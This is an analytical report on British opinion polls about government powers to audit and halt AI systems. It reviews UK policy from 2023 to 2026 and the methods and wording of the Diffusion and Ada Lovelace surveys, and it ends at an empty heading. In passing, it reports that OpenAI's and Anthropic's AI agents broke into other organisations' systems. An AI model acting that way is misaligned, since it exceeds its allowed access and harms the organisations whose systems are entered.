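# British public opinion on government powers to audit and halt AI systems, and on voluntary safety management by companies

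## The two approaches in Britain, and how surveys measure opinion of them

Britain has no law specifically on frontier AI, the term policymakers use for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The companies that build these systems decide for themselves which safety tests to run and when a model is ready for release. Several also voluntarily let a government institute examine new models before release. A committee of MPs now wants a regulator with the legal power to check these systems and stop dangerous ones. Polls usually find large majorities in favour of legal powers, but the size of the majority varies a good deal with how the question is asked.

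### Voluntary safety management, audit powers and halt powers

Under voluntary safety management, AI companies choose to set and apply their own safety measures and to cooperate with government testing, with no legal duty to do so. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, does the testing. A typical case is Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, which no British law required to take part. In a Commons exchange on cyber security in May 2026, reproduced by the parliamentary monitoring site Westminster Brief, a minister said that AISI had engaged with Anthropic over Mythos before deployment.

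An audit power is a legal power to make a company open its AI systems and records to inspection. Something close to this exists in finance, where the Critical Third Parties Regime lets the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England investigate and take enforcement action against outside firms that supply critical services to the financial sector, including AI and cloud providers. The government must designate a firm before the regime applies to it, and by January 2026 it had designated none. MPs on the Treasury Committee criticised this in a report covered by CoinGeek's *UK's AI approach in finance risks harm to consumers and systems*.

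A halt power is a legal power to stop the use, release or development of a particular AI system judged to be risky. In March 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks. Britain's Information Commissioner can issue comparable orders, but only for breaches of data protection law. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in September 2026 that British regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor prevent the release of one that poses unacceptable risks, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

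A halt power is also different from a pause, which here means a general stop to developing more powerful AI. The two are easily confused because people who want a regulator to halt one company's training run often talk of "pausing" it. Someone can want the state to be able to block a single bad model and still want the rest of the industry to continue at full speed, so support for either policy is poor evidence of support for the other.

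### British policy from 2023 to the summer of 2026

In 2023 the Conservative government proposed to regulate AI without a dedicated regulator or statute. Its stated reasons were flexibility, agility and encouraging innovation, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. That November it hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park, where developers agreed to submit new models to the new institute for testing.

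The agreement ran into trouble within months. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had found that the institute could not get access to some developers' models, although testing before release was meant to be a focus of its work. The agreement had no terms that could be enforced, so in May 2024 the committee asked the next government to publicly name any developer that withheld its models.

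That same month, at a second summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds in advance for intolerable risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. On its face this is a fairly strong promise to halt, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them.

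The Lords Communications and Digital Committee was already calling for mandatory safety tests on high-risk models in February 2024, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The committee wanted these tests although it considered apocalyptic worries about AI exaggerated. Its report also criticised the government's view of safety as too narrow.

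Labour then went into the 2024 general election promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won, and the King's Speech that summer contained a similar commitment, but no bill followed. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to make regulations on AI safety, chiefly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but that they had not used the power by mid-October 2026.

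Ministers' language changed along with the timetable. In September 2025 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told Parliament in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, by the regulators who already oversee each field. That works well enough for a hospital's diagnostic tool, but a general-purpose model that has not yet been released has no point of use and so no obvious regulator. The manifesto had promised to bind the makers of such models. In a Lords debate in June 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer complained that the government was legislating on cyber security but had hesitated over AI safety, and attributed the hesitation to fear of impeding growth.

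Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* describes how he abolished the technology department, moved AISI to the Cabinet Office and gave Narayan, as minister for AI, a seat at the cabinet table. Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and the question of whether to legislate came up again.

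### "Of course, we will look at it"

Narayan told the news agency Reuters that Britain would consider regulating advanced models if voluntary testing before deployment was no longer enough to protect the public, Sandle reported in *Britain says it is open to AI regulation* on 3 August 2026. If regulation came to look like a useful lever, Narayan said, "of course, we will look at it".

Narayan had a real argument for waiting. AISI has agreements that give it access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others before deployment. He said this covered almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that only the United States had anything similar. It would be awkward to replace an arrangement that already provides most of what a law would require. But his offer had little substance, because he named no test for whether the voluntary system had failed and set no date for a decision.

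The government made similar statements in the autumn. In Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), a government spokesperson warned against assuming that the existing framework would always be enough. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that he was keeping the full range of interventions under consideration. He was more dismissive at the Labour conference. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes him as unwilling to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", partly because he thought copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer cited by Breese called that an overstatement, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners rather than a ban.

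The government's position had shifted again by 12 October. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said "We will legislate wherever necessary," but added that the government would not look to law alone. He compared the moment to 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison is a good argument for building up AISI's expertise, but it also weakens the case for the voluntary approach, since the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills and AISI has no such right over a model. On 13 October senior officials gave evidence to the business committee. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee's chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, described their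 evidence as an admission that the government had still not decided how or when to act.

### What the Commons committee found missing

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) five weeks later, on 18 November, as House of Commons paper HC 689. Seven of the committee's eleven members sit for Labour, the governing party.

The committee praises AISI's work but says plainly that the institute "is not a regulator". The MPs write that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get access to new models before release or that companies will disclose incidents. It also does not settle what happens when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. A legal power would matter mainly in such disagreements, because under the voluntary approach the company's view prevails.

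Three of the ten gaps the committee lists in Britain's framework bear directly on what pollsters have asked the public. The framework lacks a statutory power to obtain access to models, independent verification of developers' safety claims, and a power to restrict or halt deployment. Developers told the MPs they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed companies applying different safety thresholds and judging their own compliance, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

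The committee proposed an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers and Law, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result. The regulator could use audit powers to require outside checks of developers' safety claims, and halt powers to temporarily stop risky training runs and tests, delay or ban a release, and take a service offline if nobody can control its risks. The committee did not propose a pause on the whole field.

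The MPs themselves point out that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. They also worry about open-weight models, because anyone can download the trained parameters and the developers cannot reliably recall them once copies spread. A British regulator could keep a service off the British market but would struggle to stop a training run in California. Poll questions about stopping "development" therefore describe more than a British law could achieve by itself, and respondents may not know that.

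On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Commons Liaison Committee that international agreement on AI should rest on four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent verification, and AI as a force for good. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he said independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk, perhaps from inside the laboratories. Byrne noted how closely the principles followed his committee's report. He also objected that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence, which a company can do when it sets the terms of verification.

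The two approaches overlap more in their aims than in their means. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The release names no bill on frontier AI. It commits the government to passing only the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services and data centres. A private member's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, the latest of several such attempts, is before Parliament, but these bills rarely become law without government backing. Governments normally reply to a select committee within two months, so the formal reply to this one would be expected in January 2027. Until the law changes, Britain will continue to rely on voluntary safety management, and the powers that pollsters describe to the public will remain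 largely hypothetical.

### Who answers a poll

Most British polls on AI use online panels. A polling company signs up a large pool of people who answer surveys for small rewards, and for each poll it invites enough of them to match the population on characteristics such as age, sex, region and past vote. This is quick and cheap, but because people choose to join the panel, the chance that a given adult ends up in the sample is unknown. People who never go online have no chance of being included, which matters more for a survey about AI than for one about a topic unrelated to technology.

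A random sample starts from a list that covers nearly everyone, in Britain usually a list of postal addresses. Researchers pick addresses by chance and then write or call, so every household on the list has a known probability of selection. Some research companies recruit standing panels this way and help people without internet access take part. Random samples cost more and take longer, and they also have a self-selection problem, because many people ignore the letter.

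Both kinds of survey then need weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. If young adults make up 10% of the population but only 50 of 1,000 respondents, the pollster counts each of them twice and everyone else slightly less than once. Weighting makes the results less precise, so the 1,000 interviews in this example give about the same statistical precision as 950 unweighted ones. It also corrects only for characteristics that the pollster has measured. If people who are keen on technology are more likely to respond in every age group, weighting by age does not correct their overrepresentation.

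The margin of error is how far a poll result might be off because of chance in who was selected. For a share p among n randomly chosen people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% support, this is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 respondents and about 2 with 2,000. The margin is much larger for small subgroups, reaching 8 points for a group of 150, so a poll of 1,000 provides little information about groups such as Green voters under 30.

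Net support, the percentage in favour minus the percentage opposed, also has a wider margin of error than either percentage alone. If 60% favour a proposal and 25% oppose it, net support is +35, with a margin of error of about 5 points in a survey of 1,000 people.

Pollsters also quote these margins for online panels, but the formula assumes random selection, so for those panels they are better read as a minimum. The margins also don't account for the effects of question wording. If two polls of 1,000 people find 60% and 80% support for what sounds like the same policy, chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap, which more likely comes from differences in the questionnaires.

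Many polls sample Great Britain (England, Scotland and Wales), while others sample the United Kingdom, which also includes Northern Ireland. The difference has very little effect on results because Northern Ireland has under 3% of the UK's population. Even if opinion there differed from the rest by 20 points, including it would move the total by roughly half a point.

### What the question offers

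The format of the question can matter a great deal more. Take an invented example about a halt power, in two versions:

- **Single proposal:** "Would you support or oppose giving a government body the power to stop the release of an AI system that it judges to be risky?"
- **Forced choice:** "Which is closer to your view? A: A government body should have the power to stop the release of an AI system that it judges to be risky. B: AI companies should decide for themselves when their systems are safe to release."

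A single-proposal question asks people how far they support one proposal, or how important they think it is. A forced-choice question gives them two opposed statements and asks which is closer to their view. Someone who thinks companies are handling safety rather well, but sees no harm in government powers as a backstop, can readily support a proposal for those powers. Given the two statements, she may well choose the one favouring voluntary management by companies. Her view is the same in both cases, but she could support the single proposal without rejecting the alternative.

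Another reason to expect bigger majorities from single proposals is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a question puts forward. Some people agree out of politeness, others because they have no view and agreeing is easiest. Suppose that 60% of the public really favour the halt power and 40% oppose it, but that 15 people in every 100, drawn proportionally from both sides, agree with anything. A pollster who asks for agreement with statement A will get 15 plus 60% of the other 85, which is 66%. One who asks for agreement with statement B will get 15 plus 40% of 85, or 49%. The two results add up to 115%, and acquiescence accounts for the extra 15 points. "Support or oppose" wording reduces acquiescence because it mentions both answers, but it still doesn't present an alternative proposal.

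A forced choice prevents respondents from agreeing with everything, which is a good reason to trust it more on a question of government powers against company discretion. But the result depends on how the losing statement is worded. Had statement B read "AI companies should be free to release risky systems", hardly anyone would have picked it, and we would have learned very little from the majority for A. A forced choice also makes respondents choose between things they might want together, such as a strong regulator and strong safety teams inside the companies. Only experiments that give different wordings to random halves of the same sample can settle how much these effects matter for questions about AI.

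Some pollsters offer a longer list of policies and ask people to pick one or a few. Percentages are then lower because each policy competes with all the others. For example, 30% of people might choose a halt power from a list of eight policies, while 80% might support the same power when asked about it alone.

A percentage in favour also doesn't show how much people care. Pollsters try to measure strength of preference by asking whether respondents prefer their chosen option strongly or somewhat, and a majority made up mostly of "somewhat" answers may not survive a hard-fought campaign. Salience is how much an issue matters to people when nobody has prompted them to think about it, and pollsters usually measure it with an open question about the most important issues facing the country. A person can strongly favour a power to halt AI systems when a pollster asks about it, but rarely think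 about AI otherwise.

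## The survey that set audit and halt powers against trust in companies

At the end of 2025, researchers asked people across the UK to choose between legal powers and voluntary safety management. Stone (2026) reports in *The UK AI Compass* that 78% preferred the government to have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems, while about 10% preferred to trust the companies and 11% were unsure. The question was forced-choice, so people agreeing with both statements could not inflate the majority. But the two statements were not equally attractive, and neither describes current British policy very well.

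### Who ran the survey and who answered it

Stone is the executive director of Diffusion, an organisation that studies public attitudes and tests political messages. Diffusion ran the survey with the research firm CPS Insights, and YouGov collected the answers from an online panel between 27 November and 19 December 2025, well before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins by their AI agents. The results came out in June 2026. The question about audit and halt powers is a small part of the study, which also included message tests and five focus groups and sorts the public into six "mindsets".

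The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic organisation, paid for the work. According to Stone, the foundation had no role in the design, analysis or conclusions, although he thanks two of its staff for their guidance and Diffusion's *The UK wants AI built for us, not over us* describes it as a partner. Diffusion also has its own view of the policy, and Stone recommends that parties back a regulator with legal powers to investigate, audit and halt, which is very close to the option that won in his survey. The question therefore deserves close scrutiny, though this is no reason to doubt YouGov's count of the answers.

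The 2,911 respondents included 250 Black adults, 250 Asian adults and 400 voters in marginal constituencies (seats won by less than 3 points in 2024). An ordinary sample of this size would contain only a hundred or so Black adults, too few to analyse separately. Pollsters therefore recruit extra people from small groups, which is called oversampling, and then weight each group back to its true share of the population. The researchers weighted by gender, age, region, ethnicity and education. They gave zero weight to the 137 people who declined to state their ethnicity or education, which left 2,774. If all 137 had preferred to trust the companies, including them would have cut the 78% to about 74%.

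The list of weighting variables does not include living in a marginal seat, so the researchers may not have fully corrected for any over-representation of the 400 marginal voters, who make up about 14% of the sample. Any resulting error in the national figure would be small. For example, if marginal voters should have made up about 7% of the sample and were 10 points more supportive of the powers than everyone else, the national figure would be 0.7 points too high.

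Past vote is also missing from the list, and this matters a little more. Only 14.7% of respondents recalled voting Conservative in 2024, against an actual vote share of 23.7%. Stone attributes the gap to faulty memory, a well-known problem, especially 17 months after an election. But a sample with too few Conservative voters would produce the same gap. If that were the cause, and support for the powers were 20 points lower among Conservatives than among other people, the true figure would be about 2 points below the published one.

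### The two statements and the answers

The question about AI safety was one of six that asked people to choose between paired statements. One statement favoured giving the government powers to investigate, audit and, "if necessary", halt "risky AI systems" from the big technology companies. The other favoured trusting the leading companies to manage safety voluntarily, so that innovation in Britain is not "slowed down by bureaucracy". Respondents picked the statement closer to their view and said how strongly they preferred it.

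The question therefore combines an audit power with a halt power and sets them against voluntary safety management. It doesn't mention a pause.

In the survey, 78% chose the powers, 10% chose the voluntary option and 11% were unsure, which adds up to 99% because of rounding. The 10% comes from the table in Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI* and matches the net support of +68 in Stone's chart. Among those who took a side, about 89% chose the powers.

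In the same table, 44% of all respondents strongly preferred the powers, while 2% strongly preferred to trust the companies. So more than half of those who wanted the powers held that view strongly, compared with about a fifth of those who preferred to trust the companies.

The split among the remaining 34% of respondents who chose the powers is less clear. The text of Stone's report describes them as people who "somewhat prefer" the powers, but his chart has three levels of conviction on each side: strong, moderate and lean. A second chart of the same question uses the same labels, so respondents almost certainly had three levels to choose from, and "somewhat" appears to cover both of the weaker ones. The chart gives figures of 44% for the strong level and 20% for one of the others, which leaves 14% for the third. The 20% are probably the moderates, but the published figures do not confirm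 this.

Either way, a clear majority of the public preferred the powers at least moderately. The figure is 64% if the 20% are moderates and 58% if they are people who only lean. Strong support for the powers was 44%, which is well short of a majority but 22 times the strong support for trusting companies.

These figures give a rough idea of how well the majority would survive a campaign against the powers. If opponents won over everyone who was unsure and everyone who only leaned towards the powers, they would still lose, by about 64% to 35% or by 58% to 41%. To win, they would also need to persuade many people with a moderate preference for the powers. Real campaigns can do this, but usually only when people discover drawbacks they hadn't thought about.

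The two charts also give different figures for net support, and the difference is unexplained. The second chart comes from a part of the study in which people answered the same questions twice. The first time they answered, net support for the powers was +57, compared with +68 in the first chart, and 12% were unsure, which works out at roughly 73% for the powers and 16% for trusting companies. If both charts cover the whole sample, the gap is too large to be due to chance, so they may count different respondents or weight them differently. The share with a strong preference for the powers is almost the same in both, at 43% and 44%, and nearly all the discrepancy is among people with weaker preferences. I therefore trust the 44% more than the exact size of the 78%. Even on the lower figures, people who prefer the powers outnumber those who prefer trusting companies by more than four to one.

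### A broader question about laws

Stone also asked the same people to choose between two broader statements. One called for strong laws to force companies to make AI safe and secure, because voluntary guidelines "aren't enough". The other called for trusting companies to "innovate responsibly" without the government getting in the way with more rules. Of the respondents, 85% chose the laws, 10% chose to trust the companies and 6% were unsure.

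Compared with the question about laws, the question about powers was more specific about what the government could do and to which companies. A person who chose "strong laws" might have had in mind a duty to label AI-generated images, a ban on certain products or large fines after something goes wrong. None of these requires giving officials the power to inspect a company's records or shut down its model.

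Support was 7 points lower for the powers than for the laws, and the gap is probably not due to chance. The share who would trust the companies was 10% in both cases, while the share who were unsure was 6% for the laws and 11% for the powers. On these totals, describing the powers made some people hesitate but did not push them towards the companies. The answer format might also explain part of the gap, because people picked a statement in the question about laws but could choose between several strengths of preference in the question about powers.

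Both questions present the voluntary approach as a matter of trusting companies, which is hard to win support for when AI companies have a net favourability of −24 in the same survey. Someone could oppose new powers without trusting the companies, for example because they think officials would use the powers badly or that existing law is enough. Neither question offers a statement that fits this view, so they have to express trust they don't feel, choose powers they don't want, or say they are unsure.

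Stone presents the 85% as a continued rise in support, from 62% in 2023 and 72% in 2024/25. The earlier figures come from another organisation's survey, which asked a different question. Even in Stone's own survey, two similar questions put to the same people at the same time produced results 7 points apart. Support may well have risen, but the difference between 72% and 85% is poor evidence of it.

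### The other five choices

The oversight question had the largest majority of the six. The table uses Diffusion's figures, and "restrictive option" means the statement that favours more protection or control.

| Subject | Restrictive option | Strongly | Other option | Strongly | Unsure | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers over risky AI systems | 78% | 44% | 10% | 2% | 11% | +68 |
| Dependence on American technology | 69% | 31% | 15% | 3% | 16% | +54 |
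| Copyright and AI training | 70% | 36% | 17% | 3% | 14% | +53 |
| Children's use of AI tools | 67% | 31% | 23% | 3% | 11% | +44 |
| National digital ID | 51% | 30% | 35% | 11% | 14% | +16 |
| Sharing anonymised NHS data | 48% | 27% | 41% | 11% | 11% | +7 |

Stone sometimes claims more than these figures support. He writes in his recommendations that between 67% and 78% of voters back the protective position on five of the six questions, but the table shows this for only four. He also writes in his summary that the public chose safety every time, although fewer than half chose the restrictive option on NHS data.

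Net support across the six results runs from +7 to +68, which helps in interpreting the oversight question because it shows that a good number of people were reading the statements. The questionnaire was very long, with 773 variables in the data, and people who answer long surveys for small rewards can get tired and click through. If many of them had picked whichever option sounded more cautious, all six results would be similar.

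The digital ID result also makes it less likely that the 78% reflects a general liking for state power. On that subject, 51% chose the option that limited the government, which was to refuse it a national ID system because it could give officials and companies too much power to track people. At least 29% of respondents must have held this view and also wanted the government to have powers over AI companies, since 51% and 78% add up to 129%.

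The oversight question stands out more for the size of its majority than for how strongly that majority felt. Of the people who chose the audit and halt powers, 56% felt strongly, but so did 56% of those who opposed sharing NHS data and 59% of those who opposed digital ID, though fewer people opposed digital ID than supported the AI powers. The oversight question was unusual in how little enthusiasm there was on the other side.

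That may be partly because of the benefits the opposing statements promised. The statement for sharing NHS data promised new treatments and better care, and the restrictive option led by only 7 points. On digital ID, the opposing statement promised easier access to public services and benefits, and the restrictive option led by 16 points. On children, the promised benefit was help with learning and creativity, and the lead was 44. On copyright and American technology, it was national competitiveness, and the leads were above 50. The statement for a voluntary approach to AI safety promised only that bureaucracy would not slow down innovation.

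So the restrictive option did worse when the alternative offered something people could picture using. Six questions on six different subjects can't prove that the benefits caused the difference, and people may care more about medical research than about AI companies. Stone explains the close result on digital ID differently, arguing that both statements raise legitimate concerns and neither sets an elite against the public. This fits the NHS question less well, because the restrictive statement there warns about private companies using people's health records, and the result was even closer. If concrete benefits matter, a voluntary option that promised earlier access to a useful medical tool would probably get more than 10%.

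### How precise the figures are

For a simple random sample of 2,774 people, the margin of error at 50% would be 1.96 × √(0.25/2,774), or about 1.9 points. Stone gives 2.7 points, which is the margin for a random sample of 0.25 × (1.96/0.027)², or about 1,300 people. Weighting has therefore left the survey only as precise as a random sample less than half its size. Stone calls 2,774 the "effective" base, but this is only the number of people with a weight above zero.

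The oversampling explains little of the loss of precision. Even if Black and Asian adults each made up twice their proper share of the sample, weighting both groups back down would reduce precision by only about 5%. The researchers must have made much larger corrections elsewhere, perhaps because the panel was short of people in certain age or education groups. Some respondents therefore count for several times as much as others, and unusual answers from a few heavily weighted people would affect the results more than the headline sample size suggests.

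Still, 1,300 is enough for a result this lopsided. With that number, the margin of error is about 2.2 points for the 78% and 3.5 points for the net support of +68. The margin for the 44% with a strong preference is 2.7 points, so sampling error alone could not be hiding a majority with strong views. Closer results need more care, such as the +7 net opposition to sharing NHS data, which has a margin of about 5 points and is barely distinguishable from a tie.

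As with any online panel, these margins are a minimum, and the true error could be larger. But support for the powers would still be close to 70% even if all 137 excluded people trusted the companies, the sample had too many marginal voters and too few Conservatives in the ways described above, and chance had inflated the figure by its full margin. The sample would have to be badly wrong in some other way for the majority to disappear, so the wording of the question is a more serious concern.

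### What the wording leaves out

The word "risky" makes the statement about powers easy to agree with, because hardly anyone wants the government to stand by while a company runs a dangerous system. The phrase "if necessary" makes the proposal sound more moderate still. In practice, people disagree about whether a system is dangerous, and the Commons business committee was worried about such disagreements. A regulator with a halt power would sometimes stop a system that later turned out to be harmless. The question gave respondents no reason to think about such mistakes, and some of them would presumably have been less keen if it had.

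The statement for voluntary management also has a loaded word, "bureaucracy", which favours the companies by making government oversight sound slow and wasteful. It pushes answers in the opposite direction from "risky", but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. "Risky" probably has the larger effect because the whole question is about danger.

Another difficulty is that the question combines three powers. Investigating a company and auditing its systems are fairly mild compared with shutting a system down. Suppose half the public want all three powers, and another 28% want inspections but think halting a system goes too far. If the second group prefer all three powers to trusting the companies, 78% would still choose powers to investigate, audit and halt, although only 50% would support a halt power by itself.

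The survey does not show that opinion divides like this. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* describes another UK survey in which 85% supported a power to remove harmful AI tools from public access, so the halt power may be popular by itself. But we cannot tell from the 78% which of the three powers people wanted most, or whether they had a clear idea of what an AI audit involves. One engineer in Stone's focus groups thought "audit" was the wrong idea and preferred mandatory safety tests, public incident reports and withdrawal of a system after verified harm.

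The question also mentions few drawbacks of the powers. The opposing statement hints at slower innovation, but respondents were not told that a product might arrive late, that a company might keep its best model out of Britain, or that a regulator would need staff and money. Such drawbacks can be real, as when people in Italy lost access to ChatGPT in 2023. Six in ten respondents had used an AI tool, and some of them might think differently about a halt power that could take away a service they rely on.

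Supporters of the voluntary approach can fairly object that the statement leaves out AISI's testing, an important part of the current arrangement. A respondent who likes that arrangement might not recognise it in a call to "trust" AI companies, and might choose government powers because only that option involves government. A better test of British policy would offer people a choice between testing by agreement and testing by law. Stone's contrast between the government's non-binding agreements and the 10% who support a voluntary approach is therefore weak, because his respondents never had the chance to choose those agreements.

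The question also did not specify who would hold the powers. It referred to "the government", which could mean ministers, an existing regulator or a new one. Diffusion uses more specific labels: "AISI Oversight" in the chart and "Independent AI Oversight" in the web table. On the page for general readers, it claims that 78% want "the AI Security Institute, or similar" to have real powers. Because people chose only between government powers and trust in companies, the result is equally compatible with the separate regulator that MPs have proposed, with new legal powers for AISI, and with leaving the decision to ministers.

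## Research institute and government surveys that ask about one power at a time

Stone's question combined investigating, auditing and halting in one option, so it could not show whether people would accept a halt power by itself. An earlier survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), covered halting separately and found that 88% of people in the UK think it important that government or regulators can stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. However, respondents did not have to choose between this power and anything else, and it is narrower than the one MPs have since proposed.

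### A random sample of 3,513 adults

The Ada Lovelace Institute studies how data and AI affect society and argues for stronger regulation. It designed the survey with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Public research funders paid for the work, and the research organisation NatCen collected the answers between 25 October and 24 November 2024, about a year before Stone's survey.

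NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* surveyed a standing panel that people cannot sign up for. NatCen recruits panel members from studies that select people at random, such as the British Social Attitudes survey. It invited 5,650 members, and 3,513 took part. Interviewers phoned 222 people who did not use the internet or preferred to talk, so the survey reached some people whom an online-only panel would miss.

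The response rate of 62% is high, but it doesn't count people who refused the original survey or declined to join the panel. The people who ignored this invitation might also differ from those who accepted. If only 70% of them would have called the power to stop a product important, the figure for everyone invited would be 81% (0.62 × 88 + 0.38 × 70), still a very large majority.

The researchers oversampled people on low incomes, people with few digital skills, and Black and Asian adults. But only 73 of the 3,513 respondents, about 2%, were aged 18 to 24, a group that makes up roughly a tenth of adults. Each of them therefore had to count for nearly five people, and this weighting alone reduces the survey's precision to about that of an unweighted survey of 2,700 people. The margin of error on the 88% is still little more than 1 point, but it would be around 11 points for results about 18-to-24-year-olds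 only.

### Stopping a product that causes harm

The survey asked people how important it was to them that the government or independent regulators have each of four powers: to stop the use of an AI product if it causes harm, to monitor the risks of AI systems, to develop safety standards, and to get safety information from developers. The researchers chose these powers because they expected them to come up if the government drafted an AI bill.

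According to the report, over 75% of respondents chose the top answer, "very important". If that figure applies to the power to stop a product, no more than 13 of the 88 percentage points came from people who thought it only fairly important. This is uncertain because the press release, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), uses the same "over 75%" for a different claim, that government or regulators should oversee AI safety, and leaves out "very". The report is probably right, since it is the fuller document and has the answer in quotation marks.

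This makes opinion look much stronger than in Stone's survey, where 44% strongly preferred the powers, but the two figures measure different things. A person can think it very important that somebody is able to withdraw a dangerous product and still have only a mild preference between government powers and company discretion in general.

An importance scale also gives respondents no way to oppose a power. Someone who thinks officials would misuse a power to stop AI products can only call it unimportant, which is not really their objection. Respondents could also support powers for government without taking any away from companies. The report describes powers for government or regulators "and not just private companies", and when asked who should be most responsible for safe use, 58% of respondents named developers and 58% named a regulator.

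The condition attached to the power matters even more, and the report words it in two ways. Its list of the four powers includes stopping a product "if it causes harm", but it gives the 88% for a product "deemed to pose a risk of serious harm". Under the first wording, a regulator would have to wait until, say, a chatbot had given someone dangerous medical advice, while under the second it could act on a warning from AISI's testers. The second is closer to a halt power over frontier AI, and harder to agree on, because somebody has to judge a risk before anything has gone wrong. Since the report uses both wordings, it is safest to treat the 88% as evidence of opinion about products that have already done damage or very obviously could.

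Both versions also concern the use of a product. The regulator that the Commons business committee wants could act before there was any product to withdraw, by delaying or banning a release or stopping a risky training run. British authorities can already order dangerous toys and electrical goods off the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that no such general power covers AI outside a few fields such as medical devices, but many respondents may not have known that, and some were perhaps endorsing what they took to be normal consumer protection.

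Before these questions, respondents had also spent much of the survey on eight uses of AI, including driverless cars, care robots, cancer scans, police facial recognition and software for assessing benefit claims. Only one of the eight, general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, is frontier AI in the sense policymakers use. Driverless cars worried people most (75% were concerned), so "an AI product" may well have made them think of a car that might crash. The 88% therefore applies to AI in general, and public opinion on the few companies that build the most capable models could be somewhat different.

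The survey asked people about the benefits of each use of AI as well as their concerns, so the earlier questions were less likely to skew answers about stopping products than questions about dangers alone would have been. Of the respondents, 86% thought AI useful for assessing cancer risk and 63% thought chatbots useful. Since 88% considered it important that regulators can stop a product, at least 51% must have held that view and also thought chatbots useful (63% + 88% − 100%).

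The small number of "don't know" answers is weaker evidence that people widely hold these preferences than the report suggests. Only 18% of respondents had heard of AI that assesses benefit claims, yet just 12% answered "don't know" when asked to pick out its advantages from a list. At least 70% of the sample therefore gave an answer despite never having heard of it. People readily give views on things they have only just learned about, and they can do the same for a regulator's powers.

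### Why the 72% is not support for a law

The survey's best-known result comes from a different question, in which NatCen asked what, if anything, would make people more comfortable with the use of AI. Respondents could choose as many answers as they liked. The most common answer was laws and regulation (72%), followed by procedures for appealing against AI decisions (65%) and information about how a system had reached a decision (61%).

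The share of people who would support a law on AI could be higher or lower than the 72% who said one would make them more comfortable with the technology. Someone who thinks AI is so dangerous that nothing could reassure them might want the strictest law on offer, but would have no reason to choose that answer. Someone who uses AI every day might choose it and still oppose a law because they think it would drive companies abroad. We cannot tell from the 72% how many people hold either view.

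Like Stone's question about strong laws, this one did not specify a law. The other popular answers suggest that many people were thinking of decisions about their own lives. Respondents could also tick more than one box, so they could choose laws without giving up another option.

Some accounts describe the result more boldly. NatCen's own summary says that 72% of adults "support laws regulating AI use", and the Ada Lovelace Institute writes of a rise in "demand" for regulation. A later NatCen press release keeps to the original meaning, reporting that about seven in ten people would feel more comfortable and that this holds across political orientations.

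The figure rose from 62% in the first survey, described in the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023). These two figures are the earlier ones in Stone's series and measure comfort, whereas the last figure comes from a choice between strong laws and trust in companies.

The rise from 62% to 72% is better evidence. Sampling error on the difference is only about 2 points, and concern also rose about every use of AI that both surveys covered, such as assessing benefit claims, where it went from 44% to 59%. But the first survey covered Great Britain, while the second covered the UK and oversampled different groups, and the Ada Lovelace Institute itself warns that comparisons are "indicative of trends, and not conclusive".

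People may also have been thinking of different technology. The first survey questioned over 4,000 adults in November 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT. Two years later, 61% had heard of such chatbots and 40% had used one. Some of the increase may come from people whose views on regulation had not changed but who now pictured something more powerful, or more likely to affect them, when they read "artificial intelligence". This may not matter to a politician, since voters will judge an AI law by their current understanding of AI.

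### The 2025 survey on safety and regulation

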